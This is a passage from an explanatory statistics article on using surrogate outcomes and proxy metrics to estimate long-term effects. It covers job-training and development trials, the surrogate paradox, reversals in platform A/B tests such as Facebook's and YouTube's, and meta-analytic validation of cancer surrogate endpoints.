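| Quarters of data | Naive estimate | Surrogate index | Effect left over |
|---|---|---|---|
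| 1 | 0.049 (0.013) | 0.011 (0.003) | 0.052 (0.010) |
| 2 | 0.087 (0.012) | 0.033 (0.003) | 0.034 (0.009) |
| 3 | 0.104 (0.011) | 0.042 (0.004) | 0.024 (0.009) |
| 6 | 0.117 (0.010) | 0.061 (0.006) | 0.004 (0.008) |
| 12 | 0.108 (0.010) | 0.065 (0.007) | −0.004 (0.006) |
| 36 | 0.064 (0.010) | 0.058 (0.009) | – |

With six quarters of data, the naive estimate is almost twice the benchmark because the programme's effects were large at first and then faded. It needs more than 25 quarters of data to come within two standard errors of the benchmark, while the index needs five. The index was also close on earnings, with six quarters of data giving an estimated gain of $239 a quarter against a true figure of $249.

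The first-quarter index shows that a small standard error can be misleading. Its conventional 95% interval runs from about 0.005 to 0.017, far below 0.064. The surrogacy test explains the error. After one quarter, the index is too low by 0.053, and the test finds a remaining effect of 0.052. After three quarters, the figures are 0.022 and 0.024. Employment in the first few months clearly fails as a surrogate, but the test finds no clear failure at six quarters. Someone using the method in practice would not have had these test results, and so would have had no direct way of knowing that three quarters were too few.

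The test of comparability, however, rejects it for employment at every reported window from five to 24 quarters. With six quarters of data, Riverside participants had long-run employment rates about 1.1 percentage points lower than people elsewhere with the same traits and early records, a gap three times its standard error. The index may still have worked because the gap was similar at all levels of early employment and so cancelled out between the treated and control groups. The test measures only the average gap, so it can't confirm this.

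We can learn little about the effect from six quarters of data without assuming both surrogacy and comparability. Athey and colleagues dropped each assumption in turn and bounded the effect using only the fact that employment must lie between 0% and 100%. The effect could lie anywhere from −0.186 to 0.124 without surrogacy, and anywhere from −0.076 to 0.194 without comparability, so both ranges include zero.

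The published figures give the benchmark's standard error as 0.012 in one place and 0.010 in another. The reported 35% gain in precision fits 0.010, allowing for rounding. An index that includes all 36 quarters of employment should reproduce the benchmark exactly, but the table gives 0.058 for that index.

The test was also easier than most, because the delayed outcome was an average over all 36 quarters, including the early ones that served as surrogates. An effect of 0.117 over the first six quarters contributes about 0.02 to the nine-year average, so nearly a third of the total effect had already occurred by the end of those quarters. The rest had to be predicted from earlier employment to later employment, which is much easier than predicting earnings at age thirty from a test score at age ten.

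Athey and colleagues propose a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in past studies, without claiming that one success validates the method everywhere. Later researchers could reuse, say, the six-quarter index for job training. They also suggest that analysts still waiting for long-term results partly check their index by using the earliest results to predict the effect on an intermediate outcome they have already observed.

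### Nine trials in development economics

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, ran the same kind of test on nine randomised trials with follow-ups of 5 to 20 years. The programmes included cash transfers in Colombia and Mexico, psychotherapy in Pakistan and deworming in Kenya. For each trial, they fitted the index on the control group and used it to predict outcomes for everyone. Because both samples came from the same trial, comparability was less of a concern than usual, and the results mainly test surrogacy.

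They tried five prediction methods, each with and without baseline traits, on 743 combinations of treatment, outcome and surrogates. All ten versions underestimated the effect on average, by 0.049 to 0.069 standard deviations of the outcome. The average true effect was 0.105, so the estimates were typically about half the true effect or less. The underestimate was greatest for large effects. On average across the trials, a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations would have appeared as 0.09. However, the standard errors were 52% as large as those from the long-term outcomes.

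Bernard and colleagues suggest reading an index estimate as a reasonable lower bound, but that seems too generous for any single decision. Their preferred method's errors averaged −0.050, with a standard deviation of 0.089. If the errors follow a bell curve, more than a quarter of the estimates were too high.

The most plausible explanation for the low average is that the surveys missed some of the routes by which the programmes worked. Deworming might raise income through schooling, which surveys record, and through social and emotional skills, which they may not. If the missing routes tend to work in the same direction as the measured ones, the index underestimates the effect. Because the index was fitted on untreated people, it could not capture any of the effect through the missing routes indirectly. Including every available surrogate instead of only the best one helped slightly. Without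 baseline traits, the average error shrank from −0.059 to −0.049.

Bernard and colleagues also blame the prediction step, because predicted outcomes varied much less between people than real outcomes did. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any sound prediction leaves out luck and so varies less than the outcome it predicts. If surrogacy and comparability hold, the average effect on the prediction still equals the average effect on the real outcome. The lower variation is a problem when it comes from noisy surrogates, as with the exams above.

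Adding baseline traits should make surrogacy more plausible, but it worsened the preferred method's average error from −0.050 to −0.064. The researchers attribute this to two errors that had partly cancelled out. Household wealth helps children stay in high school and go on to college, so leaving it out of the regression exaggerates the value of high school. That offsets some of the underestimate from missing routes. The researchers advise against relying on this offset.

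The correlation between predicted and actual outcomes ranged from 0.016 to 0.92 and had no detectable relation to the size of the bias. An analyst therefore can't judge an index by how well it predicts Y in the records, although that is the easiest thing to check. The errors were smaller for simple programmes than for complex ones (−0.016 against −0.093), but with only 16 treatments the difference could be due to chance. The evidence on longer gaps between S and Y was also inconclusive. Researchers tend to run long follow-ups where the early effects looked strong and lasting, so these nine trials may make the method look more accurate than it is.

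### Relaxing the assumptions

Missing routes make the index too small, but a hidden common cause of S and Y can make it too large, even if S carries the whole effect. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) gives an example. Let U be an unrecorded trait, such as motivation, with S = A + U and Y = S + U. Surrogacy fails here for the same reason as in the earlier example of tutoring and motivation. The action raises S by 1 and therefore Y by 1. But in records of untreated people, S = U and Y = 2S, so the index predicts an effect of 2. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) also warns of such overestimates and notes that adding short-term outcomes mainly makes it more plausible that no route is missing.

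*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) drops the assumption that S and Y have no unrecorded common cause. It instead requires two extra variables, W and Z, that are related to that cause. In a study of job training, W could be a test score from before the programme, which reflects ability but has no direct connection to the training or to early employment. Z could be a later survey of how confident people feel about looking for work. It must give no further information about final earnings once early employment, the fixed traits and the hidden cause are known. The records must include both variables, but the trial needs only W.

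Simply adding W to the regression would remove only part of the confounding, because W is a noisy measure of ability. Hung and Chen instead look for a function h(W, S, X) that satisfies

E[Y | Z, S, X, G = 0] = E[h(W, S, X) | Z, S, X, G = 0].

People with the same S and X but different Z tend to differ in the hidden trait. Because h must give the right average outcome for each of these groups, it has to correct for the trait itself and not just for the noisy measure. The function then replaces the ordinary index in the trial. This works only if W and Z are informative enough to reflect every difference in the hidden trait, W relates to the trait in the same way in both samples, and the action still has no direct effect on Y.

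They tested the method on Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. They split the trial's participants at random into two samples, hid Y in one and A in the other, and used results from years two and three to predict weekly earnings in year four. In the sample with Y hidden, the gain calculated from the real earnings was $15.30 a week. The standard index gave an estimate of $7.05, and the new method gave $16.43.

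The match is encouraging but imprecise. The new estimate has a standard error of $7.92, so its 95% interval runs from about $1 to $32 and includes the standard index's figure. Measuring earnings directly gives a smaller standard error, $5.49, so the new estimate lacks the usual gain in precision. The direction of the correction is also puzzling. If able people did better both early and late, the standard index should have been too high, but it was too low. An effect that bypasses early employment would explain this, but the method assumes there isn't one. Hung and Chen also used English as a mother tongue for Z, although employers might well pay for fluent English in year four.

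Another approach uses records that show who had the treatment. *The Surrogate Index* is for records that don't show this, and *Long-Term Quantile Treatment Effects with Combined Experimental and Observational Data* (2026) contrasts it with an assumption called latent unconfoundedness. People in the records chose whether to take the treatment, so comparing those who did with those who didn't gives a confounded estimate. Latent unconfoundedness is the assumption that short-term outcomes capture enough of the hidden differences between the two groups to correct for this. It is weaker than surrogacy because the treatment can still affect Y by a route that bypasses S. But it can't be used for a new programme, because nobody in the records has had it.

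Records can also mislead because of what happened after S. Suppose that schools used to give high scorers extra teaching for years afterwards. The early score's estimated effect in the regression would include the benefits of that teaching, so the index would exaggerate the effect of any new programme that raised scores. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) proposes estimating the effects of later investments, such as this teaching, and removing them from the historical outcomes before building the index. This requires records of those investments and a way to estimate their effects.

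Other recent work addresses cases where surrogacy may fail. *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach* (Fan, Manzanares and colleagues, 2026) keeps the comparability assumption but replaces surrogacy with an assumption about how strongly A and Y remain related among people with the same S and X. If the analyst knows the exact form of that relation, the method gives a single estimate. Otherwise it gives a range of effects.

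Liu and colleagues propose a procedure for analysts who have several candidate sets of surrogates and don't know which, if any, are valid. It starts from a benchmark estimate that doesn't rely on surrogacy. It then estimates the likely error of each surrogate-based alternative, counting both its bias relative to the benchmark and its imprecision, and picks the one with the smallest total. In large samples, the result should be at least about as accurate as the benchmark. The procedure requires observing A and Y together for at least some people, which is possible for a platform that follows a fraction of its users for a year but not for a school system whose pupils are all still ten. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) relaxes both surrogacy and comparability, but it requires the average results of many finished experiments to learn from.

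## When the proxy improves and the outcome gets worse

A proxy does more damage when it gets the direction of an effect wrong than when it understates the effect. A school system whose index captures only half of a programme's benefit would still go ahead with the programme. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, defined the surrogate paradox as a case where an action improves S, improving S improves Y, and yet the action makes Y worse. They showed that this can happen even when S meets Prentice's main criterion, counts as a principal surrogate, or carries the action's whole effect on Y.

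VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, used the term more broadly, for cases where S and Y are strongly correlated, whether or not S affects Y. Most people who rely on a proxy are closer to this position, because their old records show a correlation, not an effect. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists the three questions VanderWeele proposed for judging the danger: whether the action might harm Y by a route that bypasses S, whether the correlation between S and Y might come from confounding, and whether the action might change S in different people from those whose Y depends on S.

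### Direct harm and confounding

Suppose the test drills in the earlier example, which replace reading for pleasure, raise scores by 10 points, and each point adds half a unit to yearly earnings, for a gain of 5 units. The pupils also lose a reading habit that would have added 8 units, so they earn 3 units less a year. The drugs in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial probably caused harm in a similar way.

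An action can directly harm some people even if it lowers nobody's S and a higher S hurts nobody. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) treats this as a special case of a paradox about individuals, where the action harms more people than its effect on S and the effect of S on the outcome, taken separately, would suggest. The average outcome may still improve, so a trial that reports only averages might not show the harm.

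Confounding can reverse the sign even when the treatment affects the outcome only through the proxy. Suppose S is hours of homework and Y is a final grade. Motivated pupils do 10 hours a week and get 70, while the others do 5 hours and get 55, so each extra hour goes with 3 more points. But motivation itself adds 20 points, and each hour of homework lowers the grade by 1 point because pupils lose sleep. If the school makes everyone do two more hours, extrapolating from the old records gives a predicted gain of 6 points, but every pupil loses 2. This is a surrogate paradox by VanderWeele's definition but not by the stricter one, because homework never raised grades.

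### Averages that hide the losers

Average effects are not always transitive. An action A can raise S on average, and S can raise Y on average, without A raising Y on average. This can happen even when A affects Y only through S.

Suppose pupils need a score of 50 to graduate, and every pupil would score exactly 50 without a programme. With the programme, half of them score 70, while the other half can't keep up and score 40. The average score rises from 50 to 55, but the graduation rate falls from 100% to 50%. This happens even though the programme affects graduation only through the score, and a higher score never hurts anyone's chances.

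The error comes from predicting graduation with the average score. If the old records contain equal numbers of pupils at every score from 0 to 100, a straight line fitted to them rises by 1.5 percentage points of graduation for each point of score. A 5-point gain then appears to raise the graduation rate by 7.5 percentage points. An analyst can avoid this mistake by using the whole distribution of scores. In the records, everyone who scored 70 graduated and nobody who scored 40 did, so the predicted rate is 50%, which is correct. This method still uses a surrogate index, but the index follows the true shape of the relation between S and Y. The untutored pupils in this trial all scored 50, so an index fitted only to their results couldn't have revealed the problem.

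In another school, half the pupils already read well, and an extra point on the test adds only 0.1 units to their later earnings. The other half are struggling, and an extra point adds 1 unit to their later earnings. A new programme moves the best teachers to the stronger readers.

| | Stronger readers | Weaker readers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| Value of each point | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 |
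| Change in outcome | +0.3 | −1 | −0.35 |

Higher scores are good for every pupil, and the average score goes up, but the average outcome goes down. Multiplying the average gain by the average value of a point gives a prediction of +0.55. That leaves out a term:

average effect on Y = (average change in S × average value of a point) + covariance.

The covariance measures whether the pupils who gain most in score are also those for whom a point is worth most. Here they tend to be those for whom a point is worth least, so the covariance is negative, at −0.9, and the total is 0.55 − 0.9 = −0.35.

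Using the whole distribution of scores doesn't help this time. If everyone starts at 50, half the pupils move to 53 and half to 49, and the analyst uses records that mix the two groups to value each point at 0.55, the prediction is still +0.55. But if both the trial and the records show which group each pupil belongs to, the analyst can get the right average by predicting a gain of 0.3 for the first half and a loss of 1 for the second. In this school, a reading test from before the programme would probably be enough to tell the groups apart. In general, this method works only if someone recorded the relevant trait before anyone knew that it mattered.

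Chen, Geng and Jia built a more extreme example around drugs for irregular heartbeats, and Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016) give its numbers in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*. For 70% of patients, the drug raises the chance of a corrected heartbeat from 2% to 99%, but the correction raises the chance of a good outcome only from 98% to 99%. For the other 30%, the correction raises the chance of a good outcome from 0% to 98%, but the drug lowers the chance of a corrected heartbeat from 98% to 79%. Over all patients, the drug raises the share with a corrected heartbeat by 62 percentage points, and a corrected heartbeat raises the chance of a good outcome by 30 points, yet the drug lowers the chance of a good outcome by 5 points. The figures are invented and don't fit the real trial well, because it compared only patients whose extra beats a drug had already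 suppressed.

Yin and colleagues trace the paradox to hidden traits like the one that separates these two groups of patients. They point out that when S has only two values and carries the whole effect, and no hidden trait affects both S and Y, the effect of A on Y is the effect of A on S times the effect of S on Y. The graduation example has no hidden trait, but its scores take more than two values. If the school had counted passes instead of averaging scores, it would have seen the pass rate fall from 100% to 50%, and there would have been no paradox.

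### Conditions that rule out a reversal

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions from earlier work by Parast and colleagues that together rule out the paradox. As before, S(1) and Y(1) are a person's score and outcome with the action, and S(0) and Y(0) are their score and outcome without it.

| Condition | In symbols, for every s and y | Data needed to check it |
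|---|---|---|
| Higher scores go with better outcomes | P(Y(a) > y \| S(a) = s) rises with s | Records of S and Y |
| The action shifts the whole distribution of scores upwards | P(S(1) > s) ≥ P(S(0) > s) | A trial that measures S |
| At any given score, people who had the action do at least as well | P(Y(1) > y \| S(1) = s) ≥ P(Y(0) > y \| S(0) = s) | Y for people who had the action |

To see why they are enough, take any level of the outcome, y, and write the share of people above it as a sum over scores:

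P(Y(1) > y)
= Σ P(Y(1) > y | S(1) = s) × P(S(1) = s)
≥ Σ P(Y(0) > y | S(0) = s) × P(S(1) = s) (people with the action do at least as well at each score)
≥ Σ P(Y(0) > y | S(0) = s) × P(S(0) = s) (the action shifts scores upwards, and higher scores go with better outcomes)
= P(Y(0) > y).

The action therefore leaves at least as many people above every level of the outcome, and the average can't fall.

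These conditions are easier to satisfy than surrogacy in one respect, because they allow the action to have a positive effect on Y at a given score, whereas surrogacy requires that it have none. If tutors also teach punctuality, a surrogate index may give an inaccurate estimate of the benefit, but the extra benefit can't turn a gain into a loss.

The condition on the distribution of scores is the easiest to check, because you need only the trial's early results. In the graduation example, the share of pupils scoring above 45 falls from 100% to 50%, so the school could have seen the problem in a chart of the scores in the first summer. Old records can show whether higher scores go with better outcomes among people who did not receive the action, the only group for which the derivation uses that condition.

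The remaining condition is hard to check, because doing so requires the delayed outcomes that the proxy was meant to replace. It also fails in the example of stronger and weaker readers, if both groups start with the same wide spread of scores. After the programme, stronger readers make up more of the high scorers, but they benefit little from high scores. Weaker readers make up more of the low scorers, and low scores harm them a lot. At both ends of the scale, pupils in the programme therefore do worse than we would expect from their scores. This failure isn't visible in the scores themselves, since more pupils score above every mark. The best available evidence on whether the condition holds is usually a finished trial of a similar action, plus what is known about how the new one works.

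An action can fail a condition without being harmful. In the earlier example of tutoring and motivation, the programme helped everyone, but tutored pupils earned less than the old records predicted for their scores. A strict check would therefore have raised a false alarm.

VanderWeele's questions are less exact, but people can answer them before any outcomes are known. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this a subjective assessment and says that answering "probably not" to all three questions justifies more confidence in the proxy. The school would ask what the programme displaces, who chose to get high scores in the past, and which pupils lose a teacher.

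Yin and colleagues looked for a condition that relies on observed data instead of judgement. They considered an S and a Y that are each either good (1) or bad (0), and an action that works only through S. The analyst has S and Y for people on an old treatment, S for people on the new one, and an estimate from other research of γ, the average effect of S on Y. A reversal is impossible if γ is greater than the smaller of these two sums:

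2 × P(Y = 1, S = 1 | A = 0) + P(Y = 0, S = 0 | A = 0)

P(S = 0 | A = 1) + P(Y = 1, S = 1 | A = 0).

If γ is below the threshold, some pattern of hidden traits could produce the same data along with a reversal. Knowing only that γ is positive is never enough to rule one out. In the invented heart-drug example, γ is 0.301 and the threshold is 0.372, so a reversal remains possible.

They then applied the test to blood pressure, one of the most trusted surrogates in medicine, using a trial that assigned 4,733 people with type 2 diabetes to intensive or standard treatment. After a year, average systolic pressure was 119.3 in the intensive group and 133.5 in the standard group. In an illustrative calculation, they put the effect of normal blood pressure on ten-year survival at 1.35 percentage points. The effect would have had to exceed 68.8 points to rule out a reversal, or 92.7 points if the treatment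 could also affect survival by other routes. Even with no other routes, the data were consistent with anything from a 33-point fall in survival to a 16.5-point rise.

Yin and colleagues concluded that researchers testing blood-pressure drugs should also collect data on long-term deaths. But hardly any single risk factor could pass a test that requires an effect of 69 points, so failing it is weak evidence against blood pressure in particular. The result mainly shows that early data and a known positive effect can't establish the sign by themselves. Doctors' confidence in blood pressure has to come from other evidence, such as trials that counted strokes and deaths.

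Other statisticians have tried to measure the risk instead of ruling it out. According to *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026), Ma and colleagues calculated bounds on the share of people for whom a good result on S could hide harm to Y. Hsiao and colleagues studied how the risk of a reversal changes as a new study departs by set amounts from what earlier studies would suggest.

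### How often signs reverse

Online platforms are best placed to count reversals because they run so many experiments. Sigerson and colleagues cite evidence for the workshop participants' view that reversals are rare. In 95% of 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. Researchers at Microsoft reported in 2012 that they could not find an experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

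Neither finding rules out reversals. Two months is not very long, and Microsoft's standard excludes any experiment whose early or late result was too noisy to be significant. But the ten or so Netflix tests where the decision changed may not have been reversals, since an effect can fade until it no longer justifies a launch.

The best-known exceptions involve the quality of what users see. Sigerson and colleagues list all four cases below. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) had already described the ranking experiments at Facebook and YouTube.

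| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the control group |
| Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking of posts for a random group of users | After one month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts and other items | After two years, they were less active overall |
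| YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | By three months, watch time had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group |
| Microsoft's search engine, Bing, deliberately showed less relevant results | Users put more effort into refining their searches | They gradually lost confidence and came back less often |

At Facebook, the measures that mattered most were those against clickbait and "ad farms" (websites that exist mainly to show advertisements). A team that judged the removal of these measures after a month would have kept a change that drove users away. At YouTube, a team that stopped at three weeks would have rejected an improvement.

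The social media essay *ranking by engagement* (2023) offers a plausible explanation. Clicks and similar reactions measure how appealing something looks at first sight, and the items that look most appealing often disappoint. The essay argues that if shops sold apples only on looks, we would get beautiful apples with little taste. Users need time to learn that headlines are misleading or search results are poor, so the harm shows up late. Lost trust is therefore a route from A to Y that bypasses early activity.

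The same essay notes that this doesn't apply to everything distasteful. When platforms demote nudity, bad language or fiercely partisan politics, users often become less likely to stay, so the short-run and long-run effects are in the same direction. Reversals seem to require a gap between how good something looks and how good it turns out to be. Participants in the workshop said reversals are also more common in games that get more money from players and then lose them, and in pricing experiments, such as those at Airbnb, where the time between booking and stay can distort the early results.

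The count also depends on when the later measurement is taken and which early measure is used. Facebook compared its users after one month and again after two years, so a check at two months, like Netflix's, could easily have missed the reversal. At Bing, the number of searches and the number of return visits can move in opposite directions without either ever reversing. Most of the workshop's evidence compares early and late readings of the same metric or closely related ones, so it is less informative about proxies that differ in kind from the outcome, such as a test score used in place of earnings.

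Nobody has a representative sample of long experiments for calculating a rate. Teams usually stop experiments early when the effects are very large, good or bad, so the ones that run for months tend to have more moderate effects. Teams are especially likely to stop a change that looks bad, so they rarely find out whether its effect would have become positive later, as it did with YouTube's change.

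Suppose a platform runs 1,000 experiments, of which 500 look good at first and 500 look bad. If 10 of the first 500 and 30 of the second would eventually reverse, the true reversal rate is 4%. If the platform continues all the promising experiments but only a tenth of the others, it will see about 13 reversals in 550 long experiments, or 2.4%. If it then publishes every reversal but only one in twenty of the unremarkable results, outsiders will read about 13 reversals in 40 experiments, or roughly a third.

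Other choices about which experiments to continue could raise the platform's own count of reversals. Platforms often reserve long experiments for their most important changes, and staff may keep a test going because they suspect its early results are misleading. Noise also adds to the count, because two independent measurements of a change with no effect will have opposite signs half the time. A platform could get a fairer estimate by choosing at random, before anyone sees the results, which experiments will run for a year, and by counting only reversals too large to be chance.

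## Testing a proxy against past experiments

A school system that has run several tutoring trials and tracked students' later earnings can check whether programmes that raise scores also raise earnings. Suppose three past programmes raised scores by 2, 4 and 6 points and later raised yearly earnings by $100, $200 and $300. If we plot each trial's effect on earnings (Y) against its effect on scores (S), the three dots lie on a straight line through zero. Each point gained through tutoring has been worth $50 a year, so a new programme that raises scores by 5 points should add about $250 a year.

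This method avoids the confounding in old records because each trial assigned tutors by lottery. In the earlier example where S = A + U and Y = S + U, untreated people with one more point of S had 2 more points of Y. Across experiments that raise S by different amounts, the effect on Y always equals the effect on S, so the slope is 1, the correct value. However, each trial adds only one dot to the plot, even if it has 10,000 pupils.

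### Association between people and between trials

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues set out the standard version of this approach in 2000, two years after criticising the proportion explained. For each person in trial i, they write

S = m_i + α_i A + e_S

Y = n_i + β_i A + e_Y

where α_i is the trial's effect on S, β_i is its effect on Y, and the e terms are whatever makes one person differ from others in the same group. The individual-level association is the squared correlation between e_S and e_Y. It shows whether pupils with higher scores than their classmates go on to earn more. The trial-level association, in its simplest form, is the squared correlation between α_i and β_i, or R². It shows whether programmes that raise scores more also raise earnings more.

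A school choosing a programme needs the trial-level association. In the test-tricks example, scores predicted earnings perfectly among pupils, but the programme raised scores without raising earnings. Conversely, a single exam score may predict a pupil's earnings poorly because the pupil may have had a bad day, but luck averages out over thousands of pupils, so a trial's average effect on scores could still predict its effect on earnings very well. Medical statisticians often ask for a strong association at both levels, which *Validating ORR and PFS as surrogate endpoints* lists as a necessary condition.

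The line's slope and intercept matter as well as the correlation. *The Validity of Surrogate Endpoints in Sub Groups of Metastatic Colorectal Cancer* uses criteria from the statisticians Daniels and Hughes, under which a perfect surrogate has a line that passes through the origin and isn't flat. If the line passes through the origin, a programme with no effect on S should have none on Y. If the line also slopes, an effect on S implies an effect on Y, which Prentice's main criterion could not guarantee.

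### The surrogate threshold effect

The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on S for which the 95% prediction interval for the effect on Y excludes zero. A school can use it to judge whether a gain of 4 points is enough to act on, which it can't judge from an R² of 0.6.

Suppose the line predicts $50 in extra earnings for each point gained, and predictions for a new programme have a standard error of $150, covering both the scatter of past trials and uncertainty about the line. The lower end of the 95% interval for a gain of s points is 50s − 1.96 × 150, or 50s − 294. This exceeds zero when s is above about 5.9, so the school should expect higher earnings only from programmes that raise scores by at least 6 points. If the past trials had scattered half as much around the line, 3 points would have been enough. The new trial gives only an estimate of the programme's effect on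 S, so a cautious school would want the whole confidence interval for the score gain to lie above the threshold.

*Clinical endpoints in trials of metastasis-directed therapy in oligometastatic cancer* (2026) evaluates progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, as a surrogate for overall survival in patients whose cancer has spread to only a few places. Across 18 randomised trials, treatment effects on the two outcomes had a correlation of 0.80. The model predicted longer overall survival only if the hazard ratio for progression-free survival was 0.79 or lower, meaning that the treatment cut the rate of progression or death by at least 21%. This threshold stayed between 0.75 and 0.82 when the researchers left out any one trial. But it was 0.80 in trials that allowed up to three tumour sites and 0.54 in trials that allowed up to four, though the second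 figure comes from three trials.

Researchers don't often calculate the threshold. According to *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials*, a 2020 methods review, only 21% of the studies it covered did so, and only 12% examined the association at both levels.

### Baker's five criteria

A surrogate that fit past trials well may not predict the effect of the next treatment. *Five criteria for using a surrogate endpoint to predict treatment effect* (Baker, 2017) proposes two statistical requirements for relying on a surrogate in a new trial and three that depend on medical knowledge.

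1. The sample size multiplier is acceptable. Predicting Y from S adds error, so a trial that relies on S may need several times as many patients to be as precise as one that measures Y.
2. The prediction separation score is acceptable, meaning that the predictions distinguish clearly enough between treatments with different effects.
3. The new treatment works by a similar biological mechanism to the treatments in the past trials.
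4. Patients receive similar further treatment after S is observed.
5. There is a negligible risk of harmful side effects that appear only after S is observed.

The fourth criterion is easy to overlook. When a tumour starts to grow again, doctors usually switch the patient to another drug. If better follow-up drugs have become available since the old trials, a new treatment may delay growth as long as earlier ones did but extend survival by less. Similarly, a new school policy of giving extra lessons to everyone with a low score would help untutored pupils catch up.

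The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial would have failed the fifth criterion, because the drugs began killing patients after their extra heartbeats had already subsided, but nobody knew that beforehand. A researcher can compute the first two criteria from past trials, but must judge the other three for a treatment that is still new.

### How well cancer surrogates predict survival

Cancer research has used this method more than any other field, with mixed results. *Overall Survival Benefits of Cancer Drugs Approved in China* (2022) looked at 73 approved uses of cancer drugs that had no documented survival benefit. For 35 of them, the researchers found no published study of how well the surrogate tracked survival. They found at least one for each of the other 38.

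| Correlation with overall survival | Approved uses |
|---|---|
| High (0.85 or more) | 10 (26%) |
| Medium (0.7 to 0.85) | 7 (18%) |
| Low (0.7 or less) | 21 (55%) |

These drugs had not been shown to lengthen life, so their surrogates may have predicted survival less well than those of cancer drugs in general. Even so, for six of the ten uses where the surrogate had correlated highly with survival across past trials, trials of the drug found no survival benefit. Some of those drug trials may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

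Tumour shrinkage has also had mixed results as a proxy for survival. Cooper, Tappenden and colleagues (2020), in *A systematic review of meta-analyses assessing the validity of tumour response endpoints*, collected 63 studies of 20 cancer types. The strength of the association between shrinkage and survival varied widely, with no clear pattern by type of cancer, and shrinkage appeared to be less strongly associated with overall survival than with progression-free survival.

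Many of these correlations are also too imprecise to show whether the surrogate is reliable. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* (2026) describes the rule used by Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care. A surrogate is highly reliable if the whole 95% confidence interval for the correlation is at or above 0.85, and invalid if the whole interval is at or below 0.70. The correlation of 0.80 in the 18 trials above has an interval from 0.64 to 0.91, so it meets neither condition. Filis, Filis and colleagues (2026), in *Progression-free survival 2 (PFS2) as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival (OS)*, studied the time until breast cancer progresses for a second time and found a correlation of 0.71, with an interval from 0.20 to 0.89. Even a correlation of 0.71 leaves about half the variation in survival effects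 unexplained.

People who decide which drugs to pay for often don't see even these figures. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* (2025) reviewed cancer drug appraisals by NICE, the body that advises England's health service, and found an explicit measure of association for only 6 of 37 surrogates.

### A slope from nothing

The dots on the graph are estimates, and their errors can be correlated even when the true effects are not. Suppose that, by chance, the lottery in one trial gives tutors to slightly more motivated pupils. Their average score and average earnings will both be too high. In another trial, slightly less motivated pupils get the tutors, and both averages are too low. When these trials are plotted together, raising scores will appear to raise earnings, even if tutoring does nothing.

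To see how large the illusion can be, suppose that true effects on Y are unrelated to true effects on S. Across experiments, the true effects on S have a variance of 1, the noise in the estimates of those effects also has a variance of 1, and the noises in S and Y have a covariance of 0.8. The slope of a regression is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the one on the horizontal axis:

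slope = (0 + 0.8) / (1 + 1) = 0.4.

The true slope is zero. If it were −0.5, the regression would give (−0.5 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.15, so a proxy that moves against the outcome would appear to move with it.

Adding more experiments makes the estimate more precise but doesn't reduce its bias. In the model in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026), the observed covariance matrix of the effects is the true one plus 2Ω/n, where Ω is the covariance matrix of S and Y among individuals and n is the number of people in each group. The bias, 2Ω/n, shrinks only when n grows. Platforms can see this bias in their own data by randomly reshuffling which users count as treated. Sigerson and colleagues point out that these placebo experiments still show strong relations between metrics, even though none has a true effect.

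Long, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials*, showed how badly this can mislead medical researchers. The surrogate was the reduction in late-stage cancers, and the outcome was the reduction in cancer deaths. They simulated sets of ten trials, 100 times for each case, and fitted the usual regression.

| Simulated trials | People per group | Average slope | How often the test found a relation |
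|---|---|---|---|
| Screening has no effect on stage or deaths | 20,000 | 0.93 | 94% |
| Screening always reduces late-stage cancers by 12.5% but never reduces deaths | 20,000 | 0.96 | 86% |
| Mixed effects, with a true slope of zero | 20,000 | 0.46 | 17% |
| Mixed effects, with a true slope of zero | 100,000 | 0.12 | 7% |

In the first two cases, the true effect on the surrogate never varies, so the trials contain no information about the slope. The correct result would be a very wide interval. Long and colleagues also proved that the errors must be positively correlated whenever late-stage cancer is deadlier than early-stage cancer, as it always is in practice. Giving more weight to larger trials does not remove the bias.

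They then returned to four ovarian screening trials in which earlier researchers had found a correlation of 0.99. For two of the trials, the 90% confidence region included zero effect on both late-stage cancers and deaths. For a third, it included zero effect on deaths. The fourth had only 27 cancer deaths in total. Four trials like these can't show that the surrogate is good, however high the correlation.

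Trials with low statistical power can't show that a proxy is bad. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* (2026) simulated screening trials in which advanced cancer was a valid surrogate for death. The trials had a 76% chance of detecting the effect on advanced cancer but only a 37% chance of detecting the effect on deaths. Many trials of a useful screening test would therefore find fewer advanced cancers but no clear fall in mortality. People have taken this pattern in a large British ovarian cancer screening trial as proof that the surrogate fails.

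### Removing the shared noise

The simplest remedy is to run larger experiments, but a platform has a limited number of users. It could also keep only the experiments with the largest effects, where noise matters less, but it would risk fitting the line to a few unusual changes.

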